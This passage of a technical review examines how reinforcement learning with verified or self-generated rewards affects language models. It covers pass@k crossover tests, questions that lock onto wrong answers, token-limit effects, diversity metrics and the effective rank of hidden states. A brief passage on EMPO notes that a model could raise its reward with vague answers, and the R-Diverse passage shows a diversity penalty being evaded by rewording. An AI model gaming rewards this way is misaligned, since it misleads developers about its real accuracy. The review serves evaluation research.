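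For each question $i$, Yang subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's and calls the result $\psi_i(k)$. The average over $m$ questions is the difference curve $\hat D(k)$. Its standard error is $\hat\sigma(k)=\hat s(k)/\sqrt m$, where $\hat s(k)$ is the standard deviation of $\psi_i(k)$ across questions. To find out how far the whole curve could stray by chance, Yang draws one random number $g_i$ per question from a standard normal distribution and computes

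$$Z^*(k)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\big(\psi_i(k)-\hat D(k)\big)$$

for every $k$, keeping the same $g_i$ throughout. The largest value of $|Z^*(k)|/\hat s(k)$ over all $k$ measures the worst excursion in that draw. Yang repeats this 4,000 times and takes the 95th percentile, $\hat c$. The band $\hat D(k)\pm\hat c\,\hat\sigma(k)$ then contains the entire true curve with a probability of about 95%. Yang accepts a crossover only if the band lies wholly above zero at some $k$ and wholly below zero at a larger $k$.

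Using the same random number for a question at every $k$ preserves the correlation between results at neighbouring values of $k$. The usual alternative, which treats each $k$ as a separate test and divides the error rate among them, is much too strict here. In one simulated design, it detected a real loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for the shared random numbers.

Suppose the developer has enough samples to know each success rate in the exam well, and SOUND's five errors fall among the 40 harder questions. LOCKED's deficit of 39 points at $k=16$ is then about eight standard errors, while SOUND's deficit of 3.9 points is 1.8 standard errors. With 100 questions, the test would confirm a crossover for LOCKED but not for SOUND.

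Yang applied the test to nine publicly released models trained with verified rewards, using 1,000 mathematics problems and the same limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response as earlier work. Only one model met the criterion. The upper edge of its band fell below zero from $k=114$ onwards, but by less than 0.1 points, and the model no longer met the criterion after a correction for testing several models. It was one of four models that Yue and colleagues had studied. On Yang's problems, the curves of all four visibly cross those of their base models, between $k=25$ and $k=74$, but the other three crossings could be noise.

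Those four crossings could still be real. All are in the same direction, and a design of this size has little power to confirm small losses. For another of the nine models, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimates that the test had only a 14% chance of confirming the crossover implied by a statistical model fitted to the data.

### How token limits change the result

Evaluations limit response length, and a response that hits the limit before its final answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less focused responses than trained ones, so a short limit lowers their scores more. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

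| Token limit | Base model cut off | Trained model cut off | Gain at $k=1$ | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | visible from $k=27$, not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | confirmed, starting between $k=9$ and $k=33$ |

The 8,000-token limit hid the crossover and more than doubled the apparent gain in pass@1. A token limit can also make trained models look worse than the base model. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, the evaluation cut off 50% of the base model's responses but 61% to 82% of those from two trained models. Both trained models then scored below the base model at every $k$ up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, they improved on the base model's pass@1 and showed no confirmed loss.

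Truncation is less likely to explain the visible crossings for the three Qwen models that Yue and colleagues studied, because their base models hit Yang's limit on fewer than 2% of responses.

Self-generated rewards could cause large asymmetries of this kind. A tight length limit would mainly penalise the base model if the reward shortens responses, or the trained model if the reward makes them long and repetitive. The developer should record how often each model hits the limit and, if the rates differ, repeat the comparison with a higher limit.

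### Results on new problems

Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appear in DeepScaleR's training set, and drew 128 samples per problem from each model, with a limit of 32,768 tokens to avoid truncation.

| Trained model | Difference at $k=1$ | Difference at $k=128$ | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes, starting between $k=11$ and $k=61$ |
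| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes, starting between $k=12$ and $k=63$ |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

Narrowing at large $k$ therefore occurs in some models but not all. These results can't show whether model size explains the difference, because the four models also differ in training data and length of training.

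Yang also trained one 1.5-billion-parameter base model in several ways and measured pass@k up to $k=4096$ on 3,000 new problems. Four runs with verified rewards fell behind the base model between $k=178$ and $k=234$ and stayed behind. At $k=4096$ they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, although the test confirmed a crossover for only one of them. A fifth run, with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, beat the base model at every $k$, and by 24 problems at $k=4096$. By contrast, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports an early fall in pass@k for fine-tuning, so neither finding holds for fine-tuning in general.

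### Questions that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang's counts suggest that the late loss occurs because training helps the model on some hard questions and hurts it on others, rather than making every hard question slightly harder. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 samples each. ProRL-1.5B, trained from that base model, solved one of them in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. When Yang split the ProRL-1.5B samples into halves, the first problem had 53 and 52 correct out of 64 and the second had none, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference.

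Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Across these two problems, mean accuracy rises from 11% to 41% while pass@128 falls from 100% to 50%. When a question's success rate drops from 11% to zero, its accuracy falls by only 11 points, but its pass@128 falls from about 100% to zero. More generally, $1-(1-q)^k$ is concave in the success rate $q$, so if training leaves questions with unequal success rates, pass@k is lower than it would be if they all had the same average rate.

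Of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B each had 33 (3.1%) that they failed in all 128 samples but the base model solved at least once. Across the model pairs with a crossover, the share of such problems is about 2% to 3%. Yang calls these problems "locked" and reports that removing them eliminates every crossover.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. At $k=n$, the difference between the curves is simply

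$$\hat D(n)=\frac{\text{newly solved}-\text{lost}}{m},$$

so deleting the lost questions always leaves a difference of zero or more. Some of the 33 are also bad luck. If a question has one correct sample in total among both models' samples, there is a 50% chance that it belongs to the base model even when training changed nothing. DeepScaleR lost 33 questions and newly solved about 12, and only the net loss of about 21 is evidence of damage.

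The trained models' wrong answers are better evidence. More than 99% of the responses to locked questions ended normally with a final answer, so truncation wasn't the cause. On the 1,060 problems, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses to locked questions, compared with 32% on similarly difficult questions that hadn't locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. ProRL-1.5B had 22 locked questions in the earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, and 13 of them still had no correct answer after Yang drew 4,352 samples on each.

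### Supplying the start of a correct solution

If the model failed only because its opening steps were wrong, it should succeed when given a correct opening. Yang took nine of the persistently locked questions for which the base model had written a complete correct solution, gave ProRL-1.5B the first part of that solution, and let it continue 32 times from each starting point. With up to 128 tokens of the solution, no attempts succeeded. With 512 tokens, two of 288 did, and with 2,048 tokens, six of 256 did. Even with 4,096 tokens, which is nearly the whole solution, only 17% succeeded, and five questions had no successes.

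In one locked geometry problem, the model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 samples, but the correct answer was 179/250. The simple calculation that gives 89/125 counts overlapping regions twice. The model's reasoning identified this overlap, then questioned that step and went back to 89/125.

So the model seems to tend toward the wrong answer at every stage of its reasoning, but the experiment involved only nine questions and one model. The base model's success rate from the same openings would make the result easier to interpret, because a hard problem can remain hard even after a good start.

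### Why only some questions lock

Yang's explanation is about how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training sharpens the distribution by squaring the probability of every response and rescaling, and a question has one correct response with probability 0.2. The correct response falls to 0.06 if a single wrong response has the other 0.8, but rises to 0.33 if the 0.8 is spread evenly over eight wrong responses. A verified reward then multiplies the odds of the correct response by the same factor in both cases. Two questions with the same base success rate can therefore end up with very different success rates, depending on whether one wrong answer dominates.

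Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, focuses more on rare correct answers that training fails to sample. When a question has a 1% success rate, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time and so gives no reward signal. Meanwhile, updates from other questions make the model more certain, so the rare answer can disappear before training reinforces it.

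To test this, Zhou only penalised divergence from the base model when training on questions that the base model had failed in all eight trial samples. Across three random seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ compared with ordinary training.

The two AIME problems contradict Zhou's simplified theory, in which the base success rate alone decides whether a question is gained or lost. The explanations could still be complementary, since missing samples would leave a question without correction and a dominant wrong answer would determine which answer the model ends up giving.

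### Listing the lost questions

To find locked canaries, a developer can count each question's correct samples from the base model, $c$, and from the trained model, $d$. The first list contains every question that the base model answered correctly at least once and the trained model did not answer correctly in any sample ($c>0$ and $d=0$).

An entry is more convincing when $c$ is larger. If both models have the same success rate and the same number of samples, a single correct answer comes from the base model half the time. With 128 samples per model, five correct answers would all come from the base model only about 3% of the time, and 14 would do so about once in 24,000 cases. The developer should draw fresh samples from both models for every question on the list and keep the questions that the base model solves again and the trained model doesn't. Saving the trained model's most common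 answer and its share of the samples also helps, because one repeated wrong answer is a different problem from scattered errors.

In the exam, 16 samples per model would be enough to list nearly all of the lost questions. LOCKED and WRONG-RULE would each have about 40 lost questions and identical pass@k curves, but the questions would differ. A person reading WRONG-RULE's list could notice that every question concerns a common misconception, which the curves would not show.

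### Guesses and faulty reasoning

On a multiple-choice test, a high pass@k at large $k$ requires no knowledge. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of $1-0.75^{16}=0.990$, slightly higher than the exam's base model at 0.989. A random guesser would therefore lead SOUND at $k=16$ by at least as much as the base model does. For multiple-choice canaries, the developer should keep $k$ well below the number of options or replace the options with open answers.

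Open answers make lucky guesses less likely but don't rule them out. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers are more varied and so have more chances to be right by luck.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand how often right answers came from faulty reasoning. They looked at school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of samples. The base model had 25 such problems and gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model gave a valid solution to five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to account for most of the coverage on GSM8K, but the AIME sample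 is too small to show whether the same is true of harder problems.

Pass@k is more trustworthy in programming, where a sample is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck. For mathematics, some researchers use a stricter version that counts a sample only if its reasoning is also valid. A developer can apply the same rule to the lost canaries, since the list is short and the base model's correct samples can be read quickly.

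### More questions or more samples

The variance of the difference curve has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}\hat D(k)=\frac1m\Big(\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_i)+\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\psi_i\mid p_i,q_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' success rates on question $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the true difference in pass@k. Drawing more samples per question reduces only the second part, while adding questions reduces both. For one of the comparisons with a 16,000-token limit, Yang calculates that 4,000 questions with 128 samples each would detect the loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold. With 1,000 questions and 512 samples each, the cost is the same but the detection rate is only 49%.

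Labels for canaries are usually scarcer than samples. If a model loses 3% of the questions during training and newly solves 1%, as DeepScaleR did, the net loss of 2 percentage points is only 1.4 standard errors with 200 canaries. Roughly 820 canaries are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that loss at a single $k$ in a test at the 5% significance level. A set of 200 is enough to reveal a state like LOCKED, but not damage on the scale that Yang measured.

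The number of samples still limits which $k$ the developer can make claims about. If a model's success rate is 1 in 1,000 on one question and 1 in 100,000 on another, it will usually get neither right in 256 samples. But at $k=4096$, it would solve the first 98% of the time and the second only 4%. Yang fitted models to 256 samples per question and used them to predict the results at $k=4096$. For two of the five training runs, the best prediction had the wrong sign.

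### Pass@k under self-generated rewards

Published measurements of pass@k for label-free training are scarce. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced majority-vote training on unlabelled test questions, uses pass@1 as its main score, as do Lin and colleagues. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the average accuracy of 32 samples, which gives a more precise estimate of pass@1 but does not measure pass@32. Researchers who kept the number of correct samples for each question could calculate pass@k up to $k=32$ from those counts.

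*JURY-RL* reports pass@k averaged over mathematics benchmarks, with $k$ between 4 and 16. With Qwen2.5-7B, its proof-checked reward reached 64.0%, compared with 62.5% for verified rewards and 54.0% when another language model judged the answers. The proof-checked reward led the judged reward by 4 points at pass@1 and 10 at pass@k, so pass@1 alone would have understated the difference. The comparison includes neither the base model nor plain majority voting, so it can't show whether training with majority voting lost correct answers that the base model could find.

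The most direct evidence comes from *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It reports that ordinary majority-vote training severely reduces pass@k. Rewarding pass@k directly, with the majority answer treated as correct, recovered only part of the loss. The paper's own method has the model check its low-confidence answers and rewards varied response lengths on high-confidence questions. This method beat ordinary majority-vote training by 18.7 points at pass@16 and 9.8 at pass@1, averaged over six benchmarks.

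Li and colleagues also describe a possible warning sign that needs no labels. When they rewarded pass@k using true answers, the standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. With majority answers, it fell to between 400 and 650 before pass@k dropped. Measuring it takes little compute, so it can be added to any run, but it would stop being independent evidence once the reward included the bonus for varied lengths.

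Majority voting probably causes larger losses than the 2% to 3% that Yang found with verified rewards. A verified reward never directly favours a wrong answer, and Liu proves that no question would become harder if each had its own model and training followed the exact gradient. Majority voting rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer wins the vote, which is enough to lock the question, by the sharpening theorem. In the exam, this affects 40% of the questions, and the curves cross at $k=3$ instead of in the tens or hundreds.

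If real runs behave this way, the loss on training questions should be easy to measure. With eight samples per canary from each model, pass@8 would be 93% for the base model and 60% for LOCKED, a gap that could be confirmed with 100 canaries from inside the pool. Canaries from outside the pool may show a much smaller loss or none, as the 32-question experiment by He and colleagues suggests, so the developer should plot a separate pass@k curve for each set.

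## Measuring the semantic diversity of samples

If a model can solve a problem in two ways and training removes one, pass@k may not change, because the other way still reaches the answer. Diversity scores compare a model's samples with each other. Unlike pass@k, they don't require reference answers, so a developer can compute them for every question in the pool. But "diversity" can refer to the wording, the final answers or the solution methods, and the usual scores don't separate these.

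### Wording, answers and methods

Suppose a base model answers "What is 18 × 15?" eight times. In some samples it adds 180 and 90, in others it halves 18 and doubles 15 to get 9 × 30, and in the rest it subtracts 30 from 300. Five samples end in 270, two in 260 and one in 280. Training could reduce the diversity of the wording, the methods or the final answers without changing the other two.

| Reduced | Samples after training |
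|---|---|
| Wording | Every sample follows the same template, but the three methods and three answers remain |
| Answers | Every sample ends in 270, but the model still uses all three methods and varies its wording |
| Methods | Every sample adds 180 and 90, but the wording varies and some samples get the sum wrong |

Training is meant to remove wrong answers, and losing methods does no harm on this question. But if questions share strategies, as in Liu's theory, a lost method may be the only one that solves some other question.

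### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A grouping model, usually a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other. "The answer is 270" and "18 times 15 makes 270" go in the same group. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so they go in separate groups.

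The score is the entropy of the group sizes. For groups of 5, 2 and 1,

$$H=-\tfrac58\log_2\tfrac58-\tfrac28\log_2\tfrac28-\tfrac18\log_2\tfrac18\approx0.42+0.50+0.38=1.30\text{ bits},$$

which is equivalent to $2^{1.30}\approx2.5$ equally common answers. The original version weights each group by the model's probabilities for its texts, and counting samples is a simpler substitute.

When answers are numbers or letters, an exact comparison can replace the grouping model. Semantic entropy then equals the entropy within questions, so it gives no information beyond the vote counts. It's useful when the answers are sentences. With either kind of answer, it falls to 0 when all eight samples give the same answer, whether that answer is 270 or 260.

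### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

Another approach avoids groups. An encoder turns each sample into a vector $e_i$ of length 1, and samples with similar meanings should get similar vectors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, calculate two scores from the cosines between these vectors:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad \text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

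Here $K$ is the number of samples and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines divided by $K$. The first score is the mean embedding distance. The second is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023. It estimates the effective number of different samples, which is 1 if they are all identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated.

Suppose the encoder gave identical vectors to samples in the same group and perpendicular vectors to samples in different groups. With groups of 5, 2 and 1, the mean distance would be 17/28, or 0.61, because 17 of the 28 pairs come from different groups. The Vendi score would be 2.46, which equals the effective number from semantic entropy. A real encoder, however, will probably place a solution that ends in 270 very close to one that ends in 260. If the cosine between groups is 0.9, the mean distance drops to 0.06 and the Vendi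 score to 1.27, while the semantic entropy remains 1.30 bits. Both embedding scores would then barely reflect the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Because the two scores use the same cosines, their agreement isn't independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out.

### Settings that change the score

A single mistake by the grouping model can change semantic entropy a lot. Merging the two smaller groups lowers it from 1.30 bits to 0.95, and splitting the group of five into three and two raises it to 1.91. A developer should read some of the groups before trusting a trend, and keep the same grouping model throughout the run.

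The number of samples also affects the estimate, because a small sample misses rare answers. In the invented exam, the base model's answers to a question have a true entropy of 1.79 bits, but the average estimate is about 1.46 bits with eight samples and 1.7 with 32. A developer who compared eight samples per question from training with 32 from evaluation would see an increase of about a quarter of a bit in a model that hadn't changed. A difference in temperature can also look like a change in the model. If the answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces the true entropy from 1.79 to 1.42 bits.

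Encoders often cut off long responses, so the vector may not reflect the final answer. Entailment classifiers are mostly trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues apply theirs to pairs of sentences in the same position in each response. Two responses that make the same points in a different order can then look unrelated.

### Which training stage loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at each stage of training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks. None of the stages used a self-generated reward. The Think and Instruct versions both went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with verified rewards. The table shows how much of the base model's average embedding distance remained.

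| Version | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After verified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Think was fine-tuned on 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models. Instruct was then fine-tuned from that fine-tuned model on examples from more sources, so the 62% is a partial recovery from 38%. Much of that recovery disappeared during preference optimisation. On XSum, a news summarisation task, the embedding distance fell from 0.282 to 0.083 at that stage.

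Applying verified rewards directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity on average. This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears, because training that changes a model little will also preserve its diversity, and the six models trained this way scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model. There was one exception on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where single-sample accuracy rose from 1.6% to 66.5% and the Vendi score rose from 2.5 to 2.7. But in the Instruct version, verified rewards removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K in a single stage. The effect of these rewards on diversity varies and seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

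By the end of training, Think's embedding distance was 80% lower than the base model's on XSum and 78% lower on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss on PRISM to Think's two teachers, but Instruct ended at almost the same distance (0.090, compared with 0.091 for Think) despite its broader data. Having fewer teachers may explain why Think's loss came early, but not why it ended up so large.

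On creative writing, the Think model's lexical score, which counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's stories were more similar in meaning even though their wording was more varied. A developer who monitored only the wording would have concluded that diversity had improved.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning was limiting diversity, by inserting an empty reasoning block so that Think answered directly. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but their results for TL;DR summarisation contradict this. The final model's distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, 84% of the way back to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating the reference summaries in 13% of comparisons instead of 38%, so the extra variety may be mostly bad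 summaries. Results on the other tasks mostly support the claim that diversity didn't recover.

All of these scores exclude Think's reasoning traces. On mathematics, they measure variety only in the final text, so the model could still be trying several methods in its reasoning.

### Counting only the correct samples

A model that stops making mistakes will look less diverse even if it keeps every correct solution. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct samples on tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, where responses must follow instructions such as a word limit, 83% of the loss in distance remained. The figure was between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (another set of programming problems), and below 10% on HumanEval.

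The HumanEval figure is weak evidence. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23, within 16 samples, and measuring a distance requires at least two correct samples. The comparison therefore covers only a few problems that were relatively easy for the base model. A developer who filters by correctness should compare both models on the same questions, with the same number of correct samples. Filtering requires labels, so this measurement can only be made on canaries.

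Karouzos and colleagues argue that majority voting is less useful when correct responses are similar. They compare two models with about 49% accuracy on algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among correct responses gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7. But majority voting counts only final answers, so two correct responses add the same two votes whether or not they use the same method. The gain depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Diversity among correct responses probably accompanies scattered errors but doesn't cause the gain.

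The explanation for the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, needs a similar correction. Voting lowered the trained models' accuracy, from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think and from 8.1% to 8.0% for Instruct. The paper attributes this to the models having converged on the misconceptions. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, even though its samples were much more varied, so lost diversity can't be the main reason.

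### When a method disappears

To measure diversity of methods, a developer needs a rule for when two responses use the same one. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, base theirs on how responses affect each other during training. If $U_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, then an update on response $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and step size $\eta$ changes that log-probability by about

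$$\eta A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j.$$

Two responses belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and updates on all the remaining responses affect both in nearly the same way.

Comparing full gradients takes too much compute for routine monitoring, so Huang and colleagues tested whether ordinary descriptions of methods could replace them. They had another language model sort a 7-billion-parameter model's correct MATH-500 responses by method. Pairs of responses that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than pairs that used different methods. A developer can therefore have a judge model label the method in each sample, then compute the entropy of those labels.

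One of their examples is to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, which is 243/625. After training designed to preserve several strategies, the model cancelled powers of 3 and 5 in three of ten responses and multiplied everything out in the other seven. Both methods reached the right answer, and responses that used the same method were more than 95% similar in wording. If all ten were correct, the entropy would be 0 bits for the answers and 0.88 bits for the methods. But both methods use the same formula for the term and differ only in how they simplify it. A coarser judge would count them as one method, giving 0 bits, so the developer has to settle the judge's instructions before training.

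A model can lose methods even when they all earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple model with one parameter per outcome. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $a_i$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j.$$

When two outcomes have equal advantages, the more probable one gains more probability. The same equation can describe two methods of answering one question. Suppose a model uses one correct method 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and answers wrongly the rest of the time. By the time it is right 99% of the time, the first method's share of correct responses has risen from 60% to about 83%. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the result.

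When every response earns the same reward, all advantages are 0 and nothing changes, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling such a collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. The imbalance grows while the model still makes mistakes, and it grows more slowly as they disappear. Under the sharpening theorem, the two methods stay at 60 to 40, because the theorem assumes that each update moves towards the exact optimum. We don't yet know which prediction is closer for majority voting in a real language model, but labelling methods during a run could help answer this.

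Huang and colleagues go further and argue that the loss of strategies eventually destroys accuracy. They saw accuracy drop suddenly under several algorithms with verified rewards. On the sequence question, one collapsed model correctly reached 273375/703125 but then gave 9/25 as its final answer. They prove that training concentrates on one strategy and that high accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies. They report that every model they tested meets this minimum, but the minimum includes an unspecified constant, so meeting it is weak evidence. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply to GPQA, a four-option science test. A model may therefore lose strategies there without losing accuracy.

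As an early warning that needs no labels, they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index,

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\big\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's raw token scores. The index is 1 if the $G$ gradients are unrelated and $G$ if they are identical. In their runs it crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy collapsed. That threshold is very close to 1: with 16 responses and gradients of equal length, it corresponds to an average cosine of less than 0.001. They calibrated it on two untrained Qwen models, so a developer should measure the normal range on the frozen base model instead. The index would also need testing on runs with self-generated rewards.

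### Asking for the missing method

If a method no longer appears among the samples, the model may have stopped choosing it or may no longer be able to use it. A prompt that names the method can help distinguish these cases. Huang and colleagues conclude from prompt-based probes that distinct methods become increasingly inaccessible during collapse, and that the narrowing isn't harmless pruning.

A developer can run a similar probe on the canaries. Before training, another model lists several methods for each question without doing any calculation. The developer then asks the base model and the trained model to use each method, checks that the responses use it, and scores the answers. For 18 × 15, the prompt might ask for halving and doubling. If the base model succeeds in 28 of 32 attempts and the trained model in 27, the method is still available and only the model's preference has changed.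 If the trained model succeeds in only six, it has largely lost the ability to use the method.

A trained model might also fail the probe because it no longer follows instructions well, so the probe needs a control, such as asking for the method the model already prefers, along with an unrelated formatting request. Even if the model passes the probe, the missing method may not return on its own.

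Showing a model several methods during training may not be enough to preserve them. When Huang and colleagues added method suggestions to ordinary training with verified rewards, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 31 of 40 comparisons, and the largest gain was 5.5 points. For one 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, adding suggestions left accuracy on AIME 2026 at 43.3%, but it rose to 56.7% when they also penalised unequal growth of the methods. That gain is about four of the 30 problems, so the result needs repeating on a larger set.

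### When the score becomes the target

EMPO lowers semantic entropy directly by rewarding each sample according to the share of samples with the same meaning. If eight samples form groups of 5, 2 and 1, the average reward is $(5^2+2^2+1^2)/8^2=0.47$, and it reaches 1 when all eight share a meaning. A rising reward and a falling semantic entropy therefore both reflect growing agreement among the samples, and neither shows that the answers have become more accurate. The model could also raise its reward by giving answers so vague that the grouping model treats them as equivalent. Regrouping a fixed set of samples with a different model, or having a person read them, would help detect this.

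Rewarding *more* diversity causes a similar problem, which *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found in R-Zero. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another trains on them with majority-vote labels. R-Zero penalizes the question writer when its questions share too many word sequences with others in the same batch. A question about 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs shares little wording with one about 35 motorbikes and cars with 94 wheels, but both require solving $x+y=35$ and $2x+4y=94$.

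The share of new questions that a judge model considered equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even though the penalty fell during training, which suggested more varied questions. A larger store of old questions makes a match more likely, which may explain part of the increase. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and dropped to 42.9% after five, almost back to the base model's 42.6%.

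Li and colleagues compared questions by their solutions instead of their words. A coding model translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and an encoder compares the programs, including those from earlier rounds. With this penalty, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% and accuracy rose to 52.6% after five rounds. The fall in duplicates is better evidence of diversity than the improvement in the program-based score, because the reward included the program comparison but not the judge's verdicts. More than half of the new questions still duplicated old ones.

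## Measuring the effective rank of hidden states

All the measurements so far use a model's outputs. A developer with access to the model's parameters can also examine its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Image researchers detect complete and dimensional collapse by measuring how many directions such vectors use, and the same measurement also works on language models and needs no labels. The result is hard to interpret because the number of directions sometimes rises and sometimes falls during successful training, and in one study the most badly damaged model used more directions than the healthy one.

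### Counting directions

The developer collects $N$ hidden states, each a list of $d$ numbers, as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, measure how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is of little use here because noise and rounding errors make nearly all of them slightly positive.

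Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, offered a smoother count in 2007, for signal-processing problems that call for minimising the rank of a matrix. The ordinary rank is impractical to minimise because it only takes whole-number values. They turn the singular values into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

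The effective rank is 1 if all the states lie along a single line and $n$ if they extend equally in $n$ directions. Two strongly correlated measurements have an ordinary rank of 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1. Multiplying every state by the same nonzero number does not change the effective rank.

The participation ratio is a related measure. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the states' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the perpendicular directions:

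$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

Both are estimates of effective dimensionality, which Del Giudice (2020) describes as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

Several studies of language models use the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ instead of the singular values in Roy and Vetterli's formula. The eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so this version gives more weight to the largest directions. With singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, the original formula gives 3.0, the eigenvalue version 1.9 and the participation ratio 1.6. Results from different formulas therefore aren't comparable, even when two papers call their measures by the same name.

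The participation ratio is also much less sensitive than effective rank to directions with little variance. Suppose half of the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 100 others. The eigenvalue version of effective rank is 20 and the participation ratio is 4.0. If 90 of the 100 directions disappear and their variance is spread evenly over the remaining ten, the effective rank falls to 6.3, while the participation ratio only falls to 3.6.

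### What it predicts for image models

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) made effective rank a standard tool for image models with *RankMe*. They trained 110 models with five joint-embedding methods and measured how well a classifier could recognise images from each model's vectors. Within a method, models with a higher effective rank usually did better, and choosing training settings by rank gave models almost as accurate as choosing them by labels.

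They also note that a high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and that some degenerate models had full rank. Because other factors also affect performance, they advise comparing only runs of the same method. The case for measuring rank in language models is weaker still. A linear classifier can separate classes only along directions in which the vectors vary, so losing a direction can directly reduce an image model's accuracy. In a label-free run of a language model, the developer cares about the model's own answers, which may depend on very few of the directions.

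### The exam's end states

Suppose that the last hidden state before the answer in the invented exam encodes only the answer, and that the four options are represented by four perpendicular unit vectors. The developer can use the states as they are or centre them first by subtracting their average.

| End state | Effective rank, uncentred | Effective rank, centred |
|---|---|---|
| CONSTANT | 1 | undefined |
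| LOCKED | 4 | 3 |
| WRONG-RULE | 4 | 3 |
| SOUND | 4 | 3 |

Centring removes a direction because the four differences from the average add up to zero. In CONSTANT, centring turns every state into zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Roy and Vetterli exclude this case from their definition.

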